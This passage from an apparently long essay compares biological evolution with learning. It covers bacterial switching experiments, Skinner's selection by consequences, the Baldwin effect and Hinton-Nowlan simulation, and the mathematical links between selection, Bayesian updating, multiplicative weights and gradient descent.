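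Past selection might also influence which side effects are likely. *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight* discusses yeast that first ferments sugar into alcohol and then lives on the alcohol. About 85% of the first helpful mutants were better at both. Yeast's gene networks may have evolved to change these abilities together because the two phases so often follow each other. But a poorly adapted strain may simply have room to improve at everything. In most of the strains the paper describes, the next helpful mutation improved only growth on alcohol, which makes evolved coordination a less convincing explanation.

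Yeast can also evolve under several conditions in turn, but it may then adapt less well to each. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes in yeast* reports that lineages exposed to fluctuating conditions were less fit in each condition than lineages that had evolved only in that condition. This was true even for copper stress, although adapting to copper alone had not clearly reduced yeast's fitness in other conditions.

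### Bacteria that had to keep switching

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, selected bacteria directly for the ability to evolve. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can live as cells that make cellulose and form a mat on the surface of a liquid, or as cells that do neither. Each lineage had to evolve from one type to the other and back again, with six days to produce cells that formed no mat and three days to produce mat-formers again. The researchers started each round from a single colony of the required type, so every switch needed a new mutation. They replaced any lineage that failed with a copy of a surviving one.

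The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group suffered a mass extinction at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages with faulty DNA repair took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold in one group and 350-fold in the other. In the last group, which completed 80 switches, the researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, but a single gene came to account for 59% of the switches.

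This gene contains the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC, which copying errors sometimes duplicate. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra copy garbles the rest of the gene and disables it. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, or seven groups of three. Repeats also make further copying errors more likely. With five extra copies, such errors were more than 10,000 times as common in this gene as they were in the ancestor's. Once lineages began to switch in this way, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

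In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy each, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only a day per switch. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing their extra copy died out at the next one. After ten switches, the survivors averaged eight extra copies, and some had 16.

Each mutation that caused a switch helped its carrier immediately, so no cell had to give up anything for the future. But Barnett and colleagues argue that the result also required competition between lineages, which the simulated insects did not need. This difference makes sense because a cell that needs to disable the gene does equally well now whether the damage is easy or impossible to repair. The type of damage matters only later, when it affects whether the cell's lineage succeeds or dies out. In the simulated network, by contrast, a connection that produced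 the right combination of parts was already useful in the current environment.

The researchers strictly enforced the extinctions and acknowledge that such conditions are probably uncommon in nature. The most likely natural examples are disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly escape immune systems and often carry similar mutable regions. Because their descendants come in a variety of states, the same mechanism works as a hedge.

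The mutable region prepared the bacteria for two demands they had already met many times, but it had some wider benefits. Of 91 switches from mat-forming to other cells that involved the repeat, 19 came with mutations elsewhere in the genome, compared with 10 of 167 switches by other means. Two such mutations together raised the fitness of mat-forming cells by about 40%. Lineages that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways.

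A higher mutation rate across the whole genome may better prepare populations for a completely new environment. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, evolved self-copying computer programs in two environments that rewarded different logical tasks. They then examined more than three million variants of each population's most common program, each one or two mutations away. After populations had switched environments about every 30 generations, a median of about 45,800 variants suited the other environment. The median was 1 after a constant environment and 16 after random changes in the rewarded tasks. These nearby variants helped populations readapt quickly to an environment from their past. When mutation rates could also evolve, they rose in the populations that switched every 30 generations, and it was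 these higher rates that sped up adaptation to entirely new environments.

### Would more complex organisms generalize better?

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that evolvability has much larger effects when organisms also find general solutions. An animal that meets 20 kinds of dangerous snake could evolve a separate response to the outline of each, or a single response to whatever the snakes have in common. The single response would also protect it from a 21st kind. A lineage that can readily evolve general solutions accumulates abilities that each cover a class of problems, including problems it has not met.

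Frank expects such solutions to be more common in organisms with more complex gene regulation, based on a result from machine learning. As a model gets more adjustable parameters, its errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak when it has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. With many more parameters, the errors fall again. One explanation is that a large model can fit the data in many ways, and simple, general solutions take up more of the space of possibilities, so training is more likely to find them.

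If connections between genes act like parameters, yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and animals and plants better than yeast. Older gene circuits should also generalize better than recent ones. These predictions are still untested. Researchers have demonstrated the fall in errors for large machine-learning models, and simulations have shown that evolved systems can generalize, but Frank offers no new data or simulations.

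They are also hard to reconcile with the simulated insects, which generalized best when their networks had few connections. Frank assumes that biology penalizes complexity less than classical statistics does, whereas the insect model worked best with a substantial penalty. Both could be right, because the insect simulations varied the penalty on connections but not the number of genes, so they did not test whether a much larger network would generalize better. Mutation and selection also may not favour simple solutions as strongly as the training of AI models does. A good test would be to evolve networks of very different sizes in the same set of environments and then try them in other environments. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be less informative, because they differ in many other ways.

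### Changes that share nothing with the past

All of these forms of preparation depend on the future resembling the past in some way. When Parter and colleagues set random goals, circuits that had evolved under changing goals had no advantage. When the goals kept changing at random, populations typically evolved no circuit that could adapt quickly to more than one of them.

The circuits were prepared for only a small fraction of the possible goals. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 65,536 goals, and only 520 of them, less than 1%, have the structure that all the changing goals shared, in which one block deals with x and y, another with w and z, and a third combines the results. Evolution on changing goals was useful because the experimenters chose new goals from this small set.

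Whether natural environments are similarly restricted is an empirical question. Seasons, droughts and immune systems recur in related forms, but before artificial lighting, sea turtles had probably never met a regular bright light on the landward side of a beach. Animals that learn can sometimes cope with such a change within one lifetime, although their ability to learn also evolved.

After any failure, it is too easy to decide that the change had no precedent. Parter and colleagues avoided this by defining the shared structure before they tested new goals. Biologists explaining a failure in nature need a comparable account of what earlier changes had in common.

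Poor performance after a change can result from closer optimization to earlier conditions. With a fixed goal, selection for small circuits produced more efficient designs that were less able to adapt. In the insect model, further selection improved the match to past targets but worsened the match to new ones. Failure in new conditions therefore does not rule out earlier optimization, but it does not prove it either, because a randomly wired circuit would also fail. Success in new conditions is not proof of optimization, since some of the yeast generalists were just lucky.

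A population's failure to cope with a change is better evidence against selection when the population has met the same kind of change many times. The bacteria that suffered a mass extinction at the 48th switch had faced the same two demands dozens of times. Selection had repeatedly favoured the fitter cells within each culture, but it had not given the bacteria a reliable way to switch.

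## Do evolution and individual learning differ in kind?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food usually gives up within hours or days if the food stops coming, while a lineage of turtles that crawl towards lamps can change only over generations. People who say that evolution and learning differ in kind normally mean more than this difference in speed. They may mean that the causal structure differs, because evolution replaces individuals while learning changes them, or that the objective differs, because success is measured by offspring in evolution and by rewards in learning. If the two differ only in speed and medium (genes for evolution, nerve cells for learning), it seems better to call them the same kind of process.

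The answer affects whether we should judge evolution's failures in the same way as those of learning.

### The case for one kind of process

In *Selection by consequences*, first published in 1981, Skinner (1984) described a kind of causation found only in living things and the machines they make. Traits and actions become common because of the consequences of earlier ones. Under "contingencies of survival", a trait spreads when it leads to more offspring. Under "contingencies of reinforcement", an action becomes more frequent when it leads to a reward. Psychologists call this kind of learning operant conditioning. Skinner added a third level, culture, where a practice evolves because of its effect on the group.

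Skinner had set out the parallels in the 1966 essay that compared spiders with fishermen. Neither evolution nor learning can favour a variant before it occurs. A rat has to press the lever at least once for some other reason before food can make pressing more frequent, and an animal has to cry out for some other reason before its cry can spread as a warning. Both also reach complex results in stages. To teach a rat to drop marbles into a raised tube, the trainer first rewarded any movement that rolled a marble off the edge of the floor, then rewarded only movements that rolled it over one short section of the edge, and then raised that section bit by bit until it became a tube. The electric organ of the eel may also have evolved in stages, since a current too weak to stun prey could still have helped an eel sense what it was touching.

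Both processes can also preserve useless things. When a machine feeds a hungry pigeon every twenty seconds regardless of what the bird does, the pigeon develops a fixed ritual from something it happened to do before the food arrived. Skinner thought useless bodily structures presumably had a similar origin.

These parallels are suggestive, but they don't establish a common mechanism, because engineers also need raw material and work through intermediate versions. A precise definition of selection would be a better test. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, looked for one broad enough to cover evolution, the immune system and operant learning without being empty. Their definition requires replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Replication must alternate with interaction, and the interaction must determine which variants replicate more.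 The herd of fast and slow zebras meets this definition easily.

Learning fits the framework less well, because it is unclear what replicates. A pigeon's peck on Tuesday is not obviously a copy of its peck on Monday in the way that a foal's genes are copies of its parents' genes. In a later reply to criticism, Hull and colleagues conceded that operant learning posed more serious problems for them. Another critic complained that they had practically left stimuli out of their account of behaviour, even though a trained pigeon may peck only when a light is on. *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection* (Papale and Doolittle, 2024) still draws on the framework to extend Darwinian explanations further.

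In *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, Baum solves the problem of copying by requiring only that variants recur. Copying is one way for that to happen. After all, Darwin explained evolution without knowing how traits passed from parents to offspring. In Baum's version, an evolutionary process needs variation, recurrence and selection, where selection means that some variants recur more often than others because of their effects.

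The variants have to compete for a limited total. Grazing land limits the number of zebras, and the length of the day limits how much an animal can do. Suppose a pigeon spends 50 minutes of each hour pecking a left-hand key and 10 minutes pecking a right-hand one. If the right-hand key starts to yield more food and the pigeon pecks it for 45 minutes, at most 15 remain for the left-hand key. Baum also defines variants by their effects. Lever presses with the left and right paw count as the same variant if both deliver the food, much as a gene is whatever stretch of DNA produces a given effect.

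Because it drops replication, the definition may cover too much. A river that splits into several channels seems to meet all of Baum's conditions. Its water can take different routes, each day's water tends to follow the routes of the day before, and the faster channels cut deeper and so carry a growing share of the flow. If the river counts, Skinner was wrong to say that only living things and their machines show selection by consequences. One could exclude the river by requiring that the successful variant benefit something, as Sober does in his definition of optimization. But that condition concerns why a variant recurs, so it would leave open whether reproduction and learning bring variants back in the same way.

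### Sorting individuals and altering them

Skinner wrote that reinforcement selects behaviour "in a similar way" to natural selection, but on a very different time scale (quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 7* page).

Midgley and Morris, in *Skinner's Behaviorism and the Nature-Nurture Dichotomy*, find at least three distinctions in Skinner's work between contingencies of survival and contingencies of reinforcement. Contingencies of survival acted long ago, while those of reinforcement act within one life. The relevant consequence is procreation for natural selection and reward for reinforcement. Natural selection also selects genes as well as behaviour, while reinforcement selects among an individual's actions. Both processes leave a changed organism, which links past conditions to present behaviour. But natural selection produces new organisms that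 differ from their ancestors, whereas learning changes an existing organism.

In *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, a commentary on Hull, Langman and Glenn, Heschl (2001) would reserve the word "selection" for evolution. In Darwin's sense, selection means that living organisms multiply or disappear because they reproduce at different rates. Heschl describes operant learning as a largely nonrandom reorganization inside an organism.

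The biologist Richard Lewontin drew a related contrast between two ways a group can change. The stars change as a group because each star ages, but in Darwin's theory a population changes because some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others, even if no individual changes. Sober illustrates the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a room of children who can all read at a certain level. Each child may have learned to read that well, or the school may have tested many children and admitted only those who already could. In the second case, the test explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but not why any particular child can.

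On this contrast, natural selection sorts zebras, whereas learning alters pigeons. A defender of the single-process view can reply that this depends on the unit being described. Selection alters the herd by sorting zebras, and reinforcement alters the pigeon by sorting pecks. Reinforcement can change only the mixture of pecks, because each peck is over in an instant.

This reply obscures a difference in what carries variants from one round to the next. A herd that has lost its last fast zebra has to wait for mutation or migration to supply another. A pigeon that hasn't been shown a key for a month may start pecking again as soon as the key returns. No pecks had to persist in the meantime, because the pigeon's nervous system had kept the change. (Dormant seeds can bring a plant back after a year without seedlings, but the seeds are themselves members of the lineage.) So Lewontin's contrast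 identifies a real difference in causal structure between the zebra and pigeon cases. That doesn't establish that it separates evolution from everything that happens within a lifetime.

### Selection among cells in one body

The immune system is a good test because immunologists once disagreed about whether it sorts or alters. In the 1940s, a leading theory was that antibodies, the proteins that bind to germs, took their shape by folding around the germ, which would mean that the germ altered them. By the 1960s, experiments had ruled this out. Chemists unfolded antibodies and found that they regained their shape with no germ present, so the shape had to come from the protein's own sequence.

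B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, shuffle pieces of their antibody genes as they develop, so different cells bind to different shapes before they have met any germ. When a germ arrives, the cells that happen to bind to it multiply. If they divide twice a day, one cell becomes about 16,000 in a week. As they divide, their antibody genes mutate at a very high rate. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful, but cells that bind more tightly get more help from other immune cells and go on dividing. Over several weeks, the body's antibodies come to fit the germ better.

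This is sorting, with real reproduction and inheritance, and it happens inside one organism. Hull and colleagues describe the organism here as a container for the cells and germs that interact. The distinction between sorting and altering therefore doesn't match the distinction between change across generations and change within a lifetime.

Heschl also excludes the immune system, classing its mutations as internal rearrangement. The exclusion is hard to justify by the principle of differential reproduction, because B cells are alive and reproduce at different rates. It works only if the things that reproduce must be whole organisms, which is a choice about which level to describe. The mutations are concentrated in a few genes, but that doesn't justify the exclusion either, because they still arise whether or not they will help. Copying errors also became far more common in one gene of the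 bacteria that had to keep switching between two forms, and those bacteria clearly evolved by natural selection.

| | Natural selection | Selection of antibodies | Learning by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genotypes in a population | B cells in one body | Actions of one animal |
| How successful variants come back | Organisms reproduce | Cells divide | A changed nervous system makes the action more likely |
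| What decides success | Number of offspring | How well the cell binds to the germ | Rewards |
| Time for one round | A generation | Hours | Often seconds or minutes |
| What outlasts the organism | Genes in its descendants | Almost nothing | Only what others have picked up from it |

The immune system resembles evolution in its causal structure, but it resembles learning in its speed and in what it passes on to later organisms. Sorting adaptive processes into just evolution and learning is therefore too coarse.

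### Inherited and acquired information

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, thought evolution and individual learning differ in where their information comes from. He argued that an animal whose behaviour fits its surroundings must have got information about them either from selection among its ancestors or from its own experience. A male stickleback that has grown up alone will still attack a rival with a red belly. Since it has never seen a rival, the information that rivals are red must have come from selection among its ancestors.

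In a 1953 critique of Lorenz, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that calling behaviour "innate" makes people stop asking how it develops. Rearing an animal alone shows only that the behaviour can develop without the things the experimenter took away. The animal still experiences its own body, and it experienced an egg or womb before that. Lehrman cited observations of chick embryos, whose heads lie on their chests and move up and down with the heartbeat. This movement may help them learn to peck later. Even if this account is wrong, Lehrman was right that isolation cannot remove all experience. A difference in behaviour between two animals can also be due to their genes even though both needed experience to develop the behaviour.

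Skinner describes a behavior that is hard to classify as either evolved or learned. Newly hatched chicks follow the first moving object they see, which is normally their mother. Experiments by Neil Peterson suggest that they may inherit a susceptibility to the reward of being near the object, rather than the following itself. A young bird will learn to peck a key if pecking brings the object nearer, and it will even walk away from the object if an apparatus makes walking away bring the object closer. On this view, a chick follows its mother partly because, in ordinary surroundings, following brings it closer to her.

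Lorenz's question still makes sense here, but each part of the behaviour needs a separate answer. Past selection explains why closeness is rewarding, while the bird's own experience explains which object it wants to be close to and how it gets there. Skinner also denied Lorenz's claim that a good fit always proves a process of adaptation, because behaviour can have advantages that played no part in its selection. Midgley and Morris mention Susan Oyama's more radical alternative, in which nature is the product of development and nurture is the process. That seems right about how an individual develops, but a turtle hatchling that has had no chance to learn about lamps still differs from a pigeon that learned its pecking last week.

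### Where rewards come from

Reinforcement makes an action more frequent when a reward follows, whether or not the action leads to offspring. But the rewards themselves are products of natural selection, as is the taste for sugar. Baum calls things like a sweet taste, a mild temperature or a smiling child "tokens" of reproductive success, and pain and nausea tokens of failure.

Evolution supplied the objective of learning, but learning has little effect on the objective of evolution, since no amount of reward can make childlessness count as reproductive success. The two processes therefore have different objectives.

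Judged by the rewards it brings, which is the standard for learning, a habit of visiting the sweet shop succeeds even if it leads to diabetes. The pigeon that pecked too fast to eat failed by that standard, because its learned habit kept it from getting the reward. Baum adds that tokens can conflict, as when the behaviour that keeps a child smiling leaves the parent hungry.

Baum thinks that reproduction strongly constrains learning and culture. People who follow harmful customs leave fewer descendants to continue them, and the long-term harm eventually leads others to discourage the custom, as has happened with smoking, though this may take a few generations. Baum's view seems too confident as a general claim, because in the Swedish families that Goodman and colleagues studied, having fewer descendants went with greater social success for four generations.

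Animals trained by Keller and Marian Breland show that evolution supplies more than a list of rewards. Besides the pig that rooted its coins along the ground, the Brelands had chickens that learned to push plastic capsules towards customers with one or two sharp pecks. The chickens then began to grab the capsules and pound them on the floor of the cage, perhaps as if they were seed pods. The Brelands' 1961 paper, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, also describes a raccoon that had to put coins in a box. When it had two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out, as raccoons do when washing food, although this earned it nothing and delayed the reward.

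The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" and considered it a serious failure of conditioning theory. If reward were all that mattered, the animals should have settled on the quickest way to the food. Skinner replied that the facts don't show inherited behaviour to be inherently more powerful, since learned behaviour had interfered with inherited behaviour in the pigeon that pecked too fast. His point is fair, but the drift does undermine any comparison between evolution and learning that assumes reward selects freely among an animal's possible actions. Selection on ancestors has already influenced which actions an animal tends to produce when food is near and what counts as a reward.

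### How learning can guide evolution

Learning also influences evolution, without learned behaviour having to enter the genes. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that animals able to learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for selection to favour those born needing to learn less of it. This is now called the Baldwin effect. Skinner similarly reasoned that selection may make a response easier and easier to learn, in which case "some phylogenic behavior may have had an ontogenic origin" (quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 7* page, 2018).

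Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan tested the idea in a simulation, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism had a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 ways of setting them was any use. A gene for each connection could fix it correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open to learning. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, each gene had a 25% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open. During its life, an organism made 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and stopped if it found the right setting. If it had n guesses left at that point, its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

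1 + 19n/1000

An organism that never found the setting scored 1, and one that was born with it scored 20.

Without learning, about one genotype in a million would score 20 and all the others would score 1, however close they were to the right one, so selection would have almost no differences in score to act on. Even if the good genotype appeared, mating with an ordinary partner would probably break it up. About 3 in 1,000 organisms in the first generation have no wrong genes, and learning gives each of them some chance of success. An organism with 10 correct connections and 10 open ones has a 62% chance of finding the answer and an average score of about 7.9. With only 5 open connections, the average rises to about 19.4. Because organisms closer to the answer now score much higher, selection can proceed by steps.

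In the simulation, wrong genes all but disappeared within a few dozen generations, and correct ones became more common. But many genes stayed open, probably because closing the last five connections raises the average score only from 19.4 to 20, since an organism can guess five settings very quickly. Learning first helped selection find the correct settings, then removed most of the pressure to fix them in the genes. Skinner expected this second effect as well, writing that a species which learns quickly has less need of inherited behaviour.

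Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that favours learning. Their organisms can recognize the right setting as soon as they find it, learning has no drawback except the time it takes, and the right setting never changes. If it changed every few generations, selection would favour leaving more connections open to learning. Learning and selection reached the same setting by different mechanisms, which is what matters for whether they differ in kind. Nothing an organism learned passed to its offspring. Its guesses affected how many offspring it had, and therefore which genes became more common.

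### Speed, death and culture

Pope, who denies that modern people resemble a trained model in use, estimated how much faster brains learn than evolution does. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. In most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death. Pope argues that people escaped this limit by using culture to pass part of what they learn to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

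The figure of 1.2 billion can mislead because it only counts steps. One step of natural selection uses the results of every life in the population, whereas a single update in one brain may change almost nothing. The fraction of 1 in 10,000 is also an assumption. The conclusion that culture is faster is safer than the number, because by Pope's method of counting, evolution would catch up only if the fraction fell to about one in a billion.

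One critic called this account of culture somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass things on to their young without genes. Parents teach or set an example, mothers pass on useful microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave dams behind. Since such channels are useful and common, the critic would find it surprising if our ancestors had left a huge advantage unused until they learned to pass on more. The critic suggested instead that culture became a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and led to discoveries such as fire and trade. Another reader answered that, without language, none of the older channels can carry much general knowledge about the world.

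Both accounts treat culture as important, but in explaining what changed, Pope emphasizes how much learning survives death, while the critic emphasizes a new kind of search. Beaver dams show that some of what an animal has done outlasts it. They provide little evidence about how much knowledge a channel can carry, which nobody in the exchange measured.

Speed can help to show which process has acted. The African honey guide is a bird that calls to people, leads them to a bees' nest and eats the scraps of honeycomb they leave. Where people have stopped opening nests, honey guides are said to lead baboons or honey badgers instead. Skinner argued that this change was too quick for natural selection, so the birds had probably stopped calling to people because it no longer got them food. He also described how birds could have first learned to guide, though this is only a possibility. But a fast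 change is evidence of learning only because we already know that learning is faster. If a species with very short generations evolved as quickly as a bird learns, it would still be evolving, not learning.

### The argument from parity

The honey guide's call failed when people changed their habits, just as a taste for sugar failed when sweets became cheap. The call's later failure is a poor reason to think that the bird never learned anything, or that its calls were never well suited to getting honey. If failure after a change isn't evidence against past learning, it isn't evidence against past selection either. Such failure also can't show that learning and selection differ in kind, since the products of both can fail this way.

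Learned behaviour can even keep failing for longer because it suited the old conditions well. An animal that was fed for every press of a lever soon stops pressing when the food ends, but one that was fed only occasionally continues much longer. Before the change, giving up early would often have been a mistake. If each press has a 1 in 50 chance of producing food, a run of 100 presses without any happens about 13% of the time. Skinner saw only a rough parallel in evolution, where a trait that survived short periods of uselessness may survive a long one.

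The immune system fails in the same way. Antibodies that fit last year's influenza may bind poorly to this year's because the virus's surface has changed. Here too, the poor fit is not evidence that the selection of B cells went wrong last year.

Someone who thinks evolution and learning differ in kind can reply that learners recover. A pigeon that pecks too fast can itself learn to peck more slowly. The beetle on the beer bottle stays there, and its lineage can improve only if other beetles leave more offspring. This difference is real, and it arises because learning alters an individual while selection sorts among individuals. But it concerns what happens after the failure, and someone who thinks the lineage is what adapts can say that it recovers too, if it survives long enough.

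The defender can also point out that some learning doesn't wait for consequences. Skinner distinguished behaviour shaped by consequences from behaviour that follows a rule. Most people wear seat belts because they follow a rule that others derived from large numbers of accidents, not because a belt once saved them in a crash. Similarly, a driver with a good map can reach an unfamiliar town without a wrong turn. Natural selection has no such step, because a lineage can't be warned about conditions that none of its members have met. This makes rule-following the strongest case for a difference in kind. Still, it covers only part of learning, and rats and pigeons seem to do little of it. Rules can also fail when conditions change, since a map made before a bridge closed will send the driver to the wrong place.

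Anyone who holds that evolution and individual learning differ in kind has to base the difference on how the two processes work, and evidence of failure doesn't help establish that difference. The formal similarities between selection and learning don't rule it out, because they can hold even if selection sorts individuals and learning alters them. The further claim that only processes that alter an individual can optimize has to account for B cells, which get better at binding to a germ within weeks through sorting.

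## What does the shared mathematics of selection and learning show?

Some equations for natural selection match equations for learning term for term. The assumptions behind each equation, and what it leaves out, determine how far this match supports concluding, as people sometimes do, that selection is a kind of learning or that whatever is true of one must be true of the other.

### Selection in the form of Bayes' rule

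Suppose that three asexual types make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a population and have fitnesses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. As with the zebras, each type then has

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Now suppose that someone draws a coin from a bag. It has a 0.5 chance of being coin A, 0.3 of being coin B and 0.2 of being coin C, and these coins land heads with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The coin lands heads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives each coin

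new probability = old probability × its chance of heads / overall chance of heads

The arithmetic is the same in both cases:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share, or probability before the toss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Fitness, or chance of heads | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| The two multiplied | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| New share, or probability after the toss | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1 |

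A second generation in the same environment corresponds to a second head and takes type C to 65%. Fitnesses can change from one generation to the next, just as a toss can come up tails. Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) therefore compares Bayesian updating to natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". Marc Harper independently noticed the match between selection and Bayesian updating the same year, as Iacovacci recounts in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026).

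### How far a population can fall behind its best type

A useful guarantee follows from this formula. Suppose that N asexual types start out equally common, that offspring are exact copies of their parents, and that the population is large enough to ignore chance. The environment may change in any way from one generation to the next. If G₁ is the factor by which the first type multiplies over the whole period, G₂ the factor for the second, and so on, the whole population multiplies by

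G = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

None of these factors can be negative, so G is at least 1/N of the largest one. In logarithms,

ln G_best − ln G ≤ ln N

With 8 types, the shortfall never exceeds 2.08, however long the period. That is at most about 0.021 per generation over 100 generations, and 0.002 over 1,000. Savers who split their money equally among eight funds and then leave it alone have the same guarantee, because they end up with at least an eighth of what they would have had by putting everything in the best fund.

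*Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) gives the result for predictions. A forecaster who combines N experts by Bayes' rule falls short of the best expert by at most ln N, even if an adversary chooses the data. If the types or experts start with unequal shares, the limit is ln(1/s), where s is the starting share of the best one. For a type that starts as one individual in a million, the limit is 13.8.

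The guarantee compares the population with the best fixed type in hindsight, and that type may have done badly. In the earlier example, two types have fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8 that swap every generation. Each type shrinks as fast as the population, so the shortfall is zero. Yet parents that produced both types in equal numbers would have prevented the decline.

Orseau and colleagues point out that ordinary Bayesian forecasting has the same weakness, because it can fall far behind the best fixed blend of experts. Their own method avoids this by moving the weights, in each round, only part of the way from their old values to the ones Bayes' rule would give. Its shortfall against the best blend grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds.

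Selection can favour a mix of actions if some lineage already uses one. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model lineages of copied AI agents that choose between two actions. In each generation, one action is right for every copy, and only copies that take it leave descendants. Suppose the first action is right in 80% of generations. A lineage whose members always take it dies out the first time it is wrong. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies take the first action and 20% the second, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If every success produces two new copies (a made-up number), this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, while one that splits evenly doesn't grow at all. But if no lineage splits 80 to 20, selection without mutation can't produce one that does.

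### A guarantee about the past

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the population will do in the next environment. Suppose there are eight equally common types, one of which has a thick coat. For 100 cold generations, the thick-coated type has a fitness of 1.1 and the others have a fitness of 1. The population grows to about 1,720 times its original size, and 99.95% of its members have thick coats. Then the climate warms, and the fitness of the thick-coated type drops to 0.5.

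The population almost exactly halves in the next generation. After 14 warm generations, it has lost 99.94% of its members and is slightly smaller than it was at the start. The guarantee held throughout, because the population never fell below an eighth of what the best fixed type would have achieved since the beginning. The later failure is therefore compatible with a mathematical proof of earlier success.

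Bayesian learners have the same problem. Someone who has seen 100 pieces of evidence for a hypothesis, each as strong as the thick coat's advantage, will be just as slow to give it up when new evidence counts against it. Shalizi separates how well a Bayesian learner matches past data from how well it predicts new data, and needs further assumptions to prove anything about prediction. One is that the average performance of each hypothesis converges to a long-run value. In evolutionary terms, each type must have a stable long-run fitness despite the fluctuations. Selection then moves the population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness, which reduces its diversity. Such an assumption is hard to justify just before an unprecedented change.

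### Genes as players in a game

In sexual species, offspring are not copies of one parent, so the formula for whole types no longer works. In 2014, Erick Chastain and colleagues found that a related formula works for alleles. They compared selection to the multiplicative weights update algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among several actions. A player gives each action a weight and chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by a factor, which is larger for actions that would have done better.

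In this comparison, each gene is a player and its alleles are its actions. All the genes in an organism receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. An allele's success therefore depends on which alleles the other genes have. Suppose allele A gives a fitness of 1.02 with allele B of another gene and 0.99 with allele b, while the alternative to A, allele a, always gives 1. If 70% of the population has B, the average for A is 1.011 and A spreads. If only 20% has B, the average is 0.996 and A declines.

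Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, removed two assumptions that the original result needed and found that allele frequencies still match the algorithm exactly. The first assumption was that selection is weak, meaning that fitness differences are small. The second was that alleles of different genes occur together only as often as chance would predict.

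However, they conclude that the match implies nothing about the make-up of the population beyond what already follows from its settling down. The population need not settle on the best combination. If A with B gives a fitness of 1.05, a with b gives 1.03, and the mixed combinations give 1, a population that mostly has a and b will stay there, because a rare A is usually combined with b, and a rare B with a. So a population can end up with lower fitness than it could have had, even when its gene frequencies change exactly as the learning algorithm prescribes.

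### What selection cannot learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant used the comparison with learning to ask what selection could achieve in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant imagines an ideal function that gives the best response to every situation. Each organism's genome encodes a function of its own, and its performance is how well the two agree on average. In each generation, selection picks a mutant that performs better than its parent, or one that performs about equally well if there is no better one. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any of them without needing an astronomical number of generations, mutants or experiences. (Biologists use "evolvability" for a property of organisms.)

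Selection is a restricted kind of learning because it responds only to overall performance, while other learners can also use the details of each success and failure. Suppose there are 20 switches, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. If all settings are equally common, an organism that uses the wrong group is right exactly half the time, whether its group is wrong by one switch or by ten. Getting closer to the answer brings no benefit, so selection cannot guide the search through about a million possible groups. A learner that sees the settings and the right response each time can treat every case as an equation, and will usually find the group after twenty-odd cases.

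Valiant proved that selection can succeed at some simpler tasks, such as responding only when every condition on some list holds, provided that all combinations of conditions are equally common. His theory assumes that the ideal function never changes, so selection's difficulty with the switches is not caused by mismatch. The theory shows that selection can be described mathematically as a kind of learning, but that some learners can do things selection cannot.

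### Blind mutation and gradient descent

Most AI models learn by gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect its loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that loss. Mutations aren't directed toward improvement, but selection among them can have the same effect on average.

Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss rises by 1 for each unit the weight increases. A mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. We keep every mutation that lowers the loss, and keep those that raise it by d with probability exp(−d), which is 90% here. The average change in the weight is then −0.0048 per mutation. On a slope twice as steep, we keep only 82% of the upward mutations, and the average change is −0.0091, nearly twice as large. The weight therefore tends to move downhill faster where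 the slope is steeper, although we never calculate the slope. The speed depends on the slope in this way only if mutations are small. With mutations of 3 units, the average changes are −1.43 and −1.50, so doubling the slope hardly matters.

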